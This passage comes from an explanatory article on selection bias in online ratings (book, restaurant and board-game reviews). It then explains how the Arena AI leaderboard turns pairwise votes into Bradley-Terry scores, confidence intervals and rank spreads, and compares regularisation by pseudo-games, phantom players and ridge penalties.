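where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. If p is −1, so that the least interested 16% don't buy, and every buyer posts, the average is 0.29σ too high. If buyers with opinions between −0.5 and 1 also stay silent, it is 0.43σ too high. The bias disappears when φ(L) happens to equal φ(p) + φ(H), but nothing pushes a market toward that point. (The model also lets buyers know beforehand how much they will like the product, which real buyers know only roughly.)

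Underreporting matters more on some sites than on others. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compared more than 280 million reviews from 25 sites. They measured polarity as the share of ratings in the lowest and highest fifths of the scale, which would be 40% if ratings were spread evenly across the scale. More than two thirds of the sites, including Amazon, were above 40%, but RateBeer, MovieLens and Netflix were below 30%. The number of reviews per reviewer explained 39% of the variance in polarity between sites. This makes sense, because someone who reviews nearly everything skips few mediocre items.

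Sites differ in many other ways, so Schoenmueller and her colleagues also compared people who had reviewed the same restaurants on Yelp. Infrequent reviewers gave one or five stars 57% of the time, and frequent reviewers 36%. In an experiment, students who reviewed the last restaurant they had visited gave mostly moderate ratings, whereas students who reviewed the one they were most likely to write about gave polarised ratings. Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub (2024), in *Picky Eaters Make for Better Raters*, found a similar pattern on Yelp. The average ratings of users with very few ratings cluster at one and five stars, but users' averages peak at four stars once they have given about five ratings. That peak is still well above the middle of the scale, so experience probably reduces underreporting more than it reduces acquisition bias.

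Early buyers also differ from later ones. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, a manuscript that became a journal article in 2008, followed 2,203 hardback books on Amazon through 135,485 reviews. The curve that best fitted the running average of a book's reviews was

average rating = 3.89 + 0.42 × e^(−0.156 × weeks since release)

A typical book therefore starts at 4.31 stars and loses half the excess in about four and a half weeks. Each point on the curve averages all reviews so far, so the ratings in the newest reviews must have fallen faster than the curve.

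Li and Hitt fitted a trend to each book separately and found that the average rating declined for 70.8% of books, rose for 18.2% and showed no significant trend for the rest. Dropping the first five reviews of every book, in case publishers or authors' friends had planted them, changed almost nothing. Declines were more common for books by authors who had already published many, which fits the idea that an author's fans buy first.

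In Li and Hitt's model, the effect fades because the bias depends on how unusual the buyers so far are, as well as on the correlation between how attractive a product looks beforehand and how much its buyers end up liking it. If the correlation is 0.3 and attractiveness is spread evenly over the population, the keenest fifth of people have an average opinion 0.42 standard deviations above the population's average. When the keenest half have bought the product, the difference is 0.26. It reaches zero only when everybody has bought it, which never happens with a board game.

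Ratings can influence later ratings too, partly by changing who buys. For 427 of the 1,560 declining books, the average rating fell below its long-run level before recovering. The dip lasted, on average, from the 6th to the 19th week, when ratings averaged about 0.16 stars below that level. Li and Hitt attribute it to fans' praise persuading readers to buy books that didn't suit them. Hu and colleagues likewise found that consumers try to correct for self-selection but only partly succeed.

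On sites that sort posts by votes, early votes bring a post more attention, which brings more votes. In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) tested how well the resulting scores still reflect people's preferences. They showed players pairs of images from the discussion site Reddit without their scores and asked which image each player preferred. The 2,660 players made 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to nearly 90% when one image had a low score and the other was among the highest in its section of the site. Extra attention inflates a Reddit score directly because the score is up-votes minus down-votes. It affects a mean rating less, because more votes raise the mean only if later voters give higher ratings than earlier ones.

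### Heavy games, new games and backers

By January 2022, BoardGameGeek's users had entered an average of about 46 ratings each, compared with about 4 reviews per reviewer in the Amazon data that Schoenmueller and her colleagues collected. Underreporting is therefore probably milder than on Amazon. Acquisition bias may still be strong, though. *Does Crowdfunding Really Foster Innovation?* (Wachs and Vedres, 2021) describes the site as the online hub of board game enthusiasts, and enthusiasts choose their games with some care.

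The clearest sign of their tastes is that more complex games get higher ratings. phenrickson, who publishes analyses of the site's data, fitted a straight line to 21,439 games in January 2022 and found that a game's expected average rises by 0.594 for each additional point of complexity, almost the same slope as in the 2023 data. Nine of the top ten games at the time had a complexity above 3 out of 5. Newer games also had higher averages, which matches Hoekstra's earlier finding.

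Crowdfunding adds to the problem. In Wachs and Vedres's data, the share of crowdfunded games rose from almost none in 2006 to more than 30% in 2017. Wachs and Vedres describe backers as emotionally invested early adopters, but have no figures on who rates the games. But when a publisher sells a game only through its campaign, hardly anyone else has a copy, so backers must supply most of the ratings. They liked the idea enough to pay for a game that didn't exist yet, and they may be reluctant to admit that they chose badly.

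Because more complex games tend to get higher ratings, phenrickson argued that the official list was hard for "normal people" to use, and built an adjusted one. The notebook takes each game's average rating, subtracts the rating expected for its complexity, and adds the overall mean of about 6.42. Gloomhaven, with a complexity of 3.87, loses about 1.1 points, while Crokinole, a simple flicking game from 1876, gains about 0.5. The notebook then adds 1,000 dummy votes of 5.5 to get the final score.

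| Game | Complexity | Official rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crokinole | 1.25 | 62 | 1 |
| Pandemic Legacy: Season 1 | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |
| Just One | 1.05 | 142 | 3 |
| Codenames | 1.28 | 102 | 4 |
| Gloomhaven | 3.87 | 1 | 42 |
| Brass: Birmingham | 3.90 | 3 | 89 |

This corrects for complexity only if the whole slope comes from the raters. Part of it surely does. The site's users like complex games, and few people sit down to a four-hour game unless they expect to enjoy it, whereas a party game also reaches guests who didn't want to play. But complex games may also be better on average, even for the general public, and the adjustment removes that difference along with the bias. It also assumes that the effect is the same for all games of equal complexity. If newer games tend to be more complex, some of the slope is due to their age instead.

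The adjustment also doesn't help with differences between games of the same complexity. Before phenrickson added the dummy votes, the top game on the adjusted list was Flip & Fish, a very simple game with 30 ratings averaging 9.14. Adjusting with the line works only if those 30 people were typical raters of simple games, and they probably weren't.

### How large the error can be

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error that results when only some people respond:

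mean of those who respond − mean of the whole population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that responds, σ is the standard deviation of opinions in the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between people's opinions and whether they respond, counting a response as 1 and silence as 0.

The identity holds however people decide whether to respond. We multiply each person's opinion by 1 if they respond and 0 if they don't. The population average of these products is f times the respondents' mean. Subtracting f times the population mean gives the covariance between opinion and response, so the error is the covariance divided by f. By the definition of correlation, the covariance is also ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing this by f gives Meng's expression.

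Suppose 1% of a population rates a game, and the correlation between whether people rate it and the score they would give is 0.05. The error in the average is then 0.05 × √99 × σ, or about half a standard deviation. A random sample of four people has a typical error of σ/√4, which is also half a standard deviation. In a population of a million, the 10,000 self-selected ratings are therefore about as accurate as ratings from four people picked at random. If σ is 1.5 points, the error is about 0.75 of a point, which was the gap between 1st and 46th place on BoardGameGeek in January 2022.

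Even a correlation of 0.05 matters when so few people respond. If half the population likes a game and half dislikes it, that correlation means about 1.5% of those who like it rate it, compared with 0.5% of those who dislike it. Three quarters of the ratings then come from people who like the game. A threefold difference in response rates seems modest for a hobby site.

In Meng's expression, the error shrinks as more people respond if the correlation stays the same, since √((1 − f)/f) falls as f rises. But the correlation can also rise. If response rates rise to 6% and 2%, four times as many people rate the game, but three quarters of them still like it. The correlation doubles to about 0.10, and the error is still half a standard deviation.

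Random sampling works because it makes the correlation between people's opinions and whether they respond tiny, typically about 1 divided by the square root of the population size. In a large population, even a small departure from random sampling makes a sample much less accurate than a random one of the same size. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) describes Meng's example of a poll before the 2016 US election with 2.3 million responses, or about 1% of the electorate. Suppose 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else, a difference of only 0.1 percentage points. If the electorate is evenly split, the poll would put Trump's support at 47.5%, an error typical of a random sample of about 400 people.

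*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that nobody can calculate the correlation from the ratings alone, because they contain no information about the people who didn't rate. Researchers could estimate it for large surveys about COVID-19 vaccination by comparing the answers with a benchmark, but no such benchmark exists for what everyone would think of Gloomhaven. *Big data, big problems* (2021) adds that the framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias. A protest vote from someone who hasn't played the game is one such error, because the answer is wrong regardless of who gave it.

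### What dummy votes do to selection bias

Let μ be the mean rating that the target population would give a game, and let μ + b be the mean among the kind of people who rate it. The selection bias is b. Adding k dummy votes at m to n real ratings gives, on average,

(n × (μ + b) + k × m) / (n + k)

Subtracting μ leaves an error of

n/(n + k) × b + k/(n + k) × (m − μ)

As n grows with k fixed, the first fraction tends to 1 and the second to 0, so the average error tends to b. The random error also vanishes, so the score converges to μ + b. The plain mean has the same limit, so the dummy votes make no difference in the long run. On BoardGameGeek, however, the number of dummy votes grows with the site, so the score of a game that keeps a constant share of all ratings converges to a value between μ + b and 5.5. That value depends on the game's popularity and would equal μ only by coincidence.

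For example, if the target population would give a wargame an average of 6.5 and its actual raters give it 8.0, then b is 1.5.

| Number of ratings | Score with 5 dummies at 7 | Error | Score with 1,729 dummies at 5.5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.50 | +1.00 | 5.51 | −0.99 |
| 50 | 7.91 | +1.41 | 5.57 | −0.93 |
| 1,000 | 8.00 | +1.50 | 6.42 | −0.08 |
| 10,000 | 8.00 | +1.50 | 7.63 | +1.13 |
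| 100,000 | 8.00 | +1.50 | 7.96 | +1.46 |

With five ratings, the five dummies at 7 halve the selection bias, from 1.5 to 0.75. They also add an error of 0.25, because 7 is higher than this game's average would be without selection bias. Shrinkage can reduce the effect of selection when there are few ratings because it reduces the effect of all ratings.

The heavy prior at 5.5 gives a surprisingly accurate score at 1,000 ratings, and the score would be exactly right at about 1,150. This is luck, because the inflation from fans and the pull toward 5.5 cancel at only one number of ratings, which depends on the game's b and μ. If raters judged a game too harshly, a low prior would make the error worse.

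A better argument for the heavy prior is that it rewards games for having many ratings. Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive and often do not reflect*, a summary of research by Schoenmueller and her colleagues, recommends paying more attention to the number of reviews than to the average, because the number seems to reflect consumers' preferences better. Part of the evidence is that the number of reviews was more closely related to sales than the average was. But products that sell well have more buyers to review them, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

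A bias shared by every game doesn't change the order of games with so many ratings that the dummies hardly matter, because it shifts all their scores by about the same amount. With unequal numbers of ratings, a shared bias can change the order, since it affects widely rated games more. For example, if one game has 10,000 ratings and a true mean of 6.9, another has five ratings and a true mean of 7.1, and each gets five dummies at 7, they would score 6.90 and 7.05 on average without bias. If the raters of both games are a point too generous, the scores become 7.90 and 7.55, and the game with the lower true mean ranks first. Estimating the prior mean from the same generous ratings would avoid this. The dummies would then be 8 instead of 7, and the second game would score 8.05, ahead of the first game's 7.90.

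But real biases are probably not spread so evenly. Ratings fell over time for most of the books that Li and Hitt studied, but rose for nearly a fifth, and prolific authors had more fans to rate their books early. On BoardGameGeek, a game that only its backers own almost certainly has more biased ratings than Codenames.

### Assigning, weighting and modelling

The most direct remedy is to stop letting raters choose what they rate. Glenski and her colleagues chose the pairs of images themselves, and Arena's visitors choose the question but not the two models they compare in a blind vote. Schoenmueller and her colleagues asked 146 paid participants to rate the songs they knew from a list of 25. A model using a song's average Amazon rating and release date explained 0.4% of the variation in the sales ranks of 39 songs. With the survey's average in place of Amazon's, the model explained 17%, even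 though the sample was small and the participants were not typical Amazon customers.

Assignment works if the people who receive an item resemble the target population and nearly all of them respond. *GuessTheKarma* met only part of this condition, because its players had chosen to play and most had probably come from Reddit. Retailers can partly meet it by emailing a random sample of verified buyers to ask for reviews. *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems* (2017) examined four online retailers and found that such invitations made reviewers more representative. Unlike unprompted reviews, the prompted ones also showed no sign of being influenced by earlier reviews. But the emails go only to buyers, so acquisition bias remains.

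Removing acquisition bias from board game ratings would require ratings from people who wouldn't choose to play the games, such as people who hate wargames playing one for twelve hours. Readers may not need such ratings. Schoenmueller and her colleagues note that someone who already intends to buy a product may care only about the opinions of people who were also interested enough to buy it. Acquisition bias isn't a bias for that reader, whose target population is other interested buyers, but it is for a family using the same list to find its first board game.

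If assignment is impractical, a site can give more weight to ratings from people who were unlikely to rate. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, divide each observed value by the probability of observing it, which they call its propensity. Their paper uses a toy example with lovers of horror films and lovers of romances, and it is easy to put numbers to it. Let there be 100 of each, and let a horror film be worth five stars to every horror lover and one star to every romance lover. The true mean is 3. Horror lovers have a 50% chance of rating the film and romance lovers a 5% chance, so on average there are 50 fives and 5 ones, and the plain mean is about 4.6. Dividing by the propensities gives

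(50 × 5/0.5 + 5 × 1/0.05) / 200 = (500 + 100) / 200 = 3

This estimate is unbiased in general, because a rating appears with probability P and counts 1/P times when it does, so on average it counts exactly once. But the weighting increases random error. Each romance lover's rating counts twenty times here, and the typical error of the weighted mean is about 0.33 stars, still far less than the plain mean's bias of 1.6.

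Schnabel and colleagues tested the weighting method on a complete table of every user's rating of every film. They revealed about 5% of the table, with probabilities chosen to imitate the mix of ratings in the original data, and compared two sets of predictions. The first set predicted five stars for some films that users would have given one star. The second made the same number of mistakes, but on films that users would have given four stars, so it was better. Its true average error was 0.026 stars, against 0.102 for the first set. On the visible ratings alone, the second set appeared worse, with an error of 0.173 against 0.011, because one-star ratings were rarely visible. Weighting the visible ratings recovered both true errors.

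The researchers in this test knew the propensities because they had set them, but a site whose users choose what to rate has to estimate them. In the example above, estimating the romance lovers' chance of rating at 10% instead of 5% would give a mean of 2.75. Estimating propensities from users' characteristics works only if people with the same characteristics are equally likely to rate an item whatever they think of it. Underreporting bias breaks that assumption. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes checking estimated propensities for selection bias as an open problem.

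The method also requires every user to have some chance of rating every item. Someone who would never play a twelve-hour wargame has no chance of rating it, so there is no rating from them to weight.

The remaining approach is to model the ratings and the decision to rate together. The cutoffs in the working paper by Hu and colleagues are a simple example. If opinions follow a bell curve and only people beyond certain cutoffs respond, the shape of the visible ratings gives information about the missing ones. Such a model can let the chance of rating depend on the opinion itself, but it must assume a distribution for opinions that nobody has observed. Suppose that 1,000 people own a game and the 100 who rated it average 8. One model may estimate that the other 900 would also average 8, and another that they would average 6, so the mean for all owners would be either 8 or 6.2. Both models can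 fit the 100 ratings equally well, so choosing between them takes outside evidence, such as a survey of owners who never rated the game.

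## How does an AI leaderboard score a model that has few votes?

Visitors to Arena compare two answers rather than rating models, so the site has no average rating to adjust with dummy votes of 5.5. It first has to turn wins and losses into scores.

A visitor to Arena types any question, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor then picks the better answer, calls a tie, marks both as bad, or continues the conversation until one model seems better. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site reveals the names only after the vote and then draws two new models. Visitors can also compare models they pick by name, but those votes don't affect the ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who describe the original design in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to apply the same grading scale.

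Since May 2026 the ranking has also included votes from ordinary chats that Arena turns into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this gives the site many more votes per day, with longer and harder prompts.

### From votes to scores

Arena computes its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor has a strength, and only the difference between two strengths matters. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

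chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The unit of strength is called a logit. Arena multiplies strengths by a constant to put them on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings:

score = constant + (400 / ln 10) × strength

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts logits to points so that a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. One logit is therefore about 174 points, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The gaps near the top of the list are much smaller. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the first-placed model had a 58% win rate against the 20th. That is a lead of about 56 points.

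Arena estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the actual votes most probable. Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* shows that this is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Each vote becomes a row with one input per model: 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The weights that best predict the outcomes are the strengths. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, and so does a vote that both answers are bad.

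Until December 2023, Chatbot Arena used Elo ratings, which change after every game and so give recent games more influence. This suits chess players, whose ability changes, but most AI models stay the same after release. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update gave this as the reason for switching to a method that gives old and new votes equal influence.

### Three models by hand

Suppose model A has won 60 of its 100 votes against B, B has won 60 of its 100 against C, and A has won six of its only ten votes against C. If B's strength is set at 0, the symmetry of these results puts A a distance d above B and C the same distance below. Let W(x) be the chance that a model wins when its strength is x greater than its opponent's.

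At the best-fitting strengths, every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A has 66 wins, so

100 × W(d) + 10 × W(2d) = 66

We can find d by trial. We start with 0.405, the lead that gives a 60% chance of winning, but the expected number of wins is then 66.9, which is too high. A lead of 0.35 gives 65.3, which is too low, and 0.373 gives 66.0. Multiplying 0.373 by 174 converts the lead to 65 points, so if B scores 1,000, A scores 1,065 and C scores 935.

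These scores imply that A beats C 68% of the time, although A won only 60% of the ten direct votes between them. The 200 votes involving B influence the result much more than those ten. Arena can also use such chains of comparisons to score two models that have never been paired.

### A threshold and extra exposure

Arena keeps a new model off the leaderboard until its score has stabilised. This takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more, according to the site's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Recommend.Games tried the same kind of minimum on board games.

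With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's share of wins has a typical error of 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point changes the score by about 7 points, so the score's typical error is about 11 points, or slightly less if some votes are ties. A thousand votes are enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to determine the order near the top. A gap of 56 points between 1st and 20th place leaves an average of 3 points between neighbours. Two models 3 points apart would each need about 100,000 votes before the gap was larger than the 95% margin of error. Hays and colleagues put the typical number of votes per model at thousands to tens of thousands.

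Arena can also decide which models get more votes, whereas BoardGameGeek has to wait for people to play a game. In Chiang and colleagues' version, the chance of showing a pair was proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval:

s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

where n is the number of votes on that pair so far and s is the standard deviation of its results. For equal s, a pair with ten votes was about 930 times as likely to come up as a pair with a thousand. When they tested the rule in a simulation, it needed 16,400 votes to estimate the scores to a given precision, and random sampling needed 17,200. The saving is small overall, but a rule like this gets a new model onto the list sooner.

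It is less clear how much extra exposure a new model gets now. In its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of its adjustments. In its current policy, Arena describes sampling as "typically uniform" and still allows for adjustments, but no longer gives that example.

### Intervals and rank spreads

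Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with every score. It used to compute the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones, fitting the scores again and repeating this many times. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. For a single model whose opponents' strengths we treat as known, the variance of its strength is

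(sum of w² × (y − p)²) / (sum of w × p × (1 − p))²

Both sums run over the model's votes. For each vote, y is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss), p is the predicted chance of winning, and w is the vote's weight. If a model has 1,000 even matches without ties and every weight is 1, the variance is 250/250², or 0.004. Its square root is 0.063 logits, which is again 11 points, so the 95% interval extends about 21.5 points either way.

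A wide interval shows that a score is uncertain but does not change the score. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Arena's method to score eleven models, ten trained by AI agents and one by NVIDIA. The scores were based on only 795 votes, and NVIDIA's model joined on the third of four days. It scored 1,094, one point behind the leader, with an interval from 990 to 1,200.

The leaderboard also shows two kinds of rank. Arena sorts models by score to give each a raw rank, without ties, and adds a rank spread to show how far the rank might be off:

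best rank = 1 + number of other models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

"Lower end" and "upper end" refer to the confidence intervals. The page for LMArena's ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, has an example leaderboard with enough figures to try this out. The spreads below cover only the ten models on that leaderboard.

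| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118 to 1,131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,098 | 1,082 to 1,114 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| Grok 4 | 1,093 | 1,078 to 1,108 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073 to 1,086 | 4 | 2 to 9 |
| ChatGPT-4o, March version | 1,078 | 1,071 to 1,085 | 5 | 2 to 9 |

The March preview's interval is about two and a half times as wide as the winner's, which suggests it had roughly a sixth as many votes. Its raw rank is still second, because sorting by score doesn't subtract anything for uncertainty.

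The raw rank still improves on the approximate rank that Chiang and colleagues proposed, which was the best rank in the formula above. Under that rule, a model with few votes benefits from its wide interval. A new model scoring 1,090 ± 30 would tie for first place in the table, because its upper end of 1,120 is above Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower end. Ranking by a lower bound, as Miller first proposed for product ratings, would push the new model down.

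A rank spread isn't a 95% interval for the rank, because each score interval in the example, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, has its own 5% chance of missing the true score. Among 200 models, about ten intervals would miss. Chiang and colleagues widened the intervals so that, with 95% probability, all of them would contain the true scores. But for two particular models, checking whether the intervals overlap is too cautious, since the gap between the scores can be statistically significant even if the intervals overlap slightly.

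### Why rare battles count for more

In July 2025 Arena also improved its scheme for weighting votes. Each battle (Arena's word for a comparison) now gets a weight inversely proportional to how often that pair of models appears. New models have had little time to receive votes, and retired ones no longer receive any, so without weights the scores would depend mostly on the pairs that happened to be compared often.

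This wouldn't matter if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, since any connected set of pairs would then lead to the same scores in the long run. But *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that it isn't. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. No single score per model can fit both figures, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on how often each pair was compared. But correcting for such siblings hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the effect on ranks is probably small.

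The three-model example has the same problem if A really beats C 60% of the time. If A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 69% of the time. With one A–C vote for every ten A–B votes and ten B–C votes, A leads C by 130 points, and collecting more votes in the same proportions won't change that. If the three pairs had met equally often, the lead would be 94 points. Giving each A–C vote ten times the weight produces 94 points in both cases. (This assumes weights based on how often each pair meets, as Chiang and colleagues proposed.)

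The drawback is that ten votes now have the influence of a hundred but are still as noisy as ten. The table shows A's lead over C for different results in those ten votes.

| A's wins in ten votes against C | A's lead without weights | A's lead with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 105 | 0 |
| 6 | 130 | 94 |
| 8 | 154 | 200 |

Luck could easily change A's wins by two, since the typical error is about 1.5. Going from four wins to eight changes the lead by 49 points without weights and by 200 with them.

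Arena's weights give a rare battle more influence, whereas dummy votes reduce the influence of small samples. The weights increase sampling error but stop the scores from depending on the match schedule. Arena acknowledges the increase in error and reported wider intervals after the change.

This problem doesn't necessarily affect a new model. If the model has faced all its opponents equally often, its battles all get the same weight, and its score is the same as it would be without weights, provided its opponents' scores don't change. If it has faced some opponents more often than others, the weights add noise. Suppose it has 180 votes against each of five opponents and 20 against each of five others. The variance formula then gives a typical error of 18 points instead of 11, so its 1,000 votes are only as informative as 360 evenly spread ones.

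Schnabel and colleagues applied this weighting to film ratings, but Arena doesn't have to estimate the probabilities, because it sets the chance that two models are paired. Arena therefore says that its scores remain "unbiased" however it samples. That claim is reasonable for the choice of pairs, but it doesn't cover the choice of voters or prompts, which Arena doesn't control. Weighting also can't make up for a pair that was never compared, such as a new model and one that Arena retired before the new one came out.

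### Does Arena shrink its scores?

Software for logistic regression often adds a penalty for large strengths, which pulls them toward a common centre and so acts as a prior. It is hard to find out whether Arena does this.

The early evidence suggests that Arena didn't use a penalty. The formula that Chiang and colleagues published has none. In a 2024 discussion that eduagarcia started, *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, Arena's team showed the settings behind that year's March 29 leaderboard, and the penalty was off. Hays and colleagues still described the method as plain maximum likelihood in March 2026.

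In a post about extensions of the Bradley-Terry model, Arena includes a penalty multiplied by a number λ, which can be zero or more. But Arena presents the penalty as optional and mentions its use only in two other projects, RedTeam Arena and Agent Arena. The post doesn't include the setting for the main leaderboard.

All the leaderboards now run on Arena-Rank, an open-source package. LMArena's *arena rank* announcement describes the package's weights, its interval formula and an extension that adjusts scores for the style of answers, but doesn't mention a penalty. The example on the package's page doesn't set a penalty either, so it uses the software's default.

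The best evidence for what that default is comes from Huang and colleagues, who adopted the penalty in Arena's implementation for their own style-adjusted scores. They minimised

summed log loss + ¼ × sum of squared strengths

The log loss of a vote is the negative logarithm of its result's probability under the fitted scores. Strengths here are in units of 400 points. The squared sum also includes the style coefficients.

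We can convert this penalty into votes by comparing its curvature, or how sharply it rises as a strength moves away from its best value, with that of a vote. Measured in logits, a vote between two equal models has a curvature of 0.25, and the penalty has a curvature of 1 / (2 × 2.303²), or 0.094, where 2.303 is ln 10. Dividing the second by the first gives a prior strength of about 0.4 of a vote per model, compared with 1,729 votes per game in the BoardGameGeek examples. A model with 1,000 votes and a score 100 points above the centre would lose about 0.04 of a point.

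This figure assumes that the live leaderboard uses the same penalty and that its weights average 1. Even if the true prior strength were ten times as large, a model with 1,000 votes would lose less than half a point, so Arena effectively doesn't shrink the scores it publishes.

A tiny penalty is still useful because maximum likelihood can fail when data are sparse, as Glickman (2026) points out in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*. If a new model wins its first ten votes, raising its estimated strength always makes those wins more probable, so no finite estimate is best. With the penalty that Huang and colleagues describe, the model would score about 590 points above its opponents if they were at the centre of the scale. That implies a 97% chance of winning its next vote, which is far too high an estimate to base on ten votes. The 1,000-vote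 threshold keeps such a score off the leaderboard.

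## What would dummy votes look like for pairwise comparisons, and would they matter?

Maximum likelihood has no finite estimate for a model that has won every vote, as in the example of ten straight wins. Glickman uses a 5–0 record to argue that an infinite lead summarises the votes correctly but is a poor forecast, because five wins don't rule out losing the sixth vote.

The failure can also affect whole groups of models. Finite strengths exist only if every group has both won and lost at least one vote against the models outside it. If the models split into two sets that have never been compared with each other, this condition fails, and the votes contain no information about the gap in strength between the sets.

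BoardGameGeek would add dummy ratings of 5.5 to a game with five perfect ratings. Pairwise comparisons don't use ratings like these, so the dummy votes have to be match results against some opponent. Glickman describes two ways to do this.

### Fractional games between every pair

Pseudo-games give both sides of every pair a small number of additional wins, δ (delta), which can be a fraction. For two models with a 5–0 record, the estimated chance that the winner wins again becomes

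(5 + δ) / (5 + 2δ)

To choose δ, we can ask how likely a model should be to win again after winning its only vote. If the answer is q, then

q = (1 + δ) / (1 + 2δ), so δ = (1 − q) / (2q − 1)

Someone who thinks one win justifies a 75% chance of winning needs δ = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The 5–0 record then counts as 5.5 wins in six games, giving a 92% chance and a lead of 417 points. With q = 0.99, δ is only 1/98 and the same record gives 99.8%.

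This rule is based on only two competitors. On a long leaderboard, it can make the prior far too strong, because every model plays 2δ dummy games against each of the others. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22 covered 427 models. A δ of 0.5 would give each model 426 dummy games, or 30% of the total for a model with 1,000 real votes.

### A phantom opponent

The alternative is a phantom player, an imaginary competitor whose strength is fixed in advance. Every real competitor gets ρ (rho) wins and ρ losses against it, which makes 2ρ dummy votes per model however long the list is. If a model's real opponents all happen to be as strong as the phantom, its estimated chance of beating them is

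(wins + ρ) / (votes + 2ρ)

This is BoardGameGeek's formula, with dummy results that average 0.5 instead of dummy ratings of 5.5. The number of dummies is 2ρ, and the phantom's strength is the prior mean. The phantom also connects models that have never been compared with each other by giving them a common opponent.

A site could copy BoardGameGeek's low starting point by making the phantom weaker than the average model. Suppose a model has won 64% of 1,000 votes against average opponents, which puts it 100 points above them. If we add 1,729 dummy votes against a phantom 200 points below average, and count half of them as wins for the model, its score falls to about 90 points below average.

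This works only if the opponents' scores stay fixed. If the site estimated all the scores together, the balanced dummy results would shift the models' scores until the phantom was about average, and the low starting point would disappear. To keep a low starting point, the site would have to score its established models first and add the newcomers afterwards.

### Two penalties that are almost the same

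Dummy results change the quantity that the fit maximises, which is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of all the votes. Let W(x) again be the chance of winning with a lead of x logits. Pseudo-games add

δ × sum over pairs of log(W(d) × (1 − W(d)))

where d is the gap between the two models. The phantom player adds

ρ × sum over models of log(W(s) × (1 − W(s)))

where s is a model's lead over the phantom. Both terms are largest when every chance is 50%, so they pull gaps toward zero. For small x,

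log(W(x) × (1 − W(x))) ≈ −1.386 − x²/4

The constant doesn't affect the fit, so the phantom is nearly equivalent to subtracting ρ/4 times the sum of squared strengths. Statisticians call a penalty of this kind, λ times the sum of squares, a ridge penalty. For pseudo-games among J models whose strengths average zero, the squared gaps over all pairs add up to J times the sum of squared strengths. Therefore

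λ ≈ ρ/4 for the phantom, and λ ≈ δJ/4 for pseudo-games

The approximation fails for extreme competitors, because a ridge penalty pulls harder with distance while a phantom's pull levels off. The penalty that Huang and colleagues took from Arena's software matches a phantom with a ρ of about 0.19. That phantom would give the model that won its first ten votes a lead of about 690 points, while the ridge penalty gives it 590.

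Glickman tried all three methods on the 2025 Major League Baseball season, in which 30 teams played 2,430 games. He set the strength of each method by tenfold cross-validation, which means fitting the scores to nine tenths of the games, checking how well they predict the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth. The best δ was 1.26 and the best ρ was 40. With these values, the phantom added 80 dummy games to each team's 162 real ones, and pseudo-games added about 73, spread across the team's 29 opponents. The best prior was therefore about equally strong under both methods.

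| Team | Strength without a penalty | Pseudo-games | Phantom | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee Brewers | 0.386 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.240 |
| Toronto Blue Jays | 0.347 | 0.228 | 0.223 | 0.207 |
| Philadelphia Phillies | 0.344 | 0.239 | 0.234 | 0.219 |
| Kansas City Royals | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Colorado Rockies | −0.979 | −0.643 | −0.629 | −0.580 |

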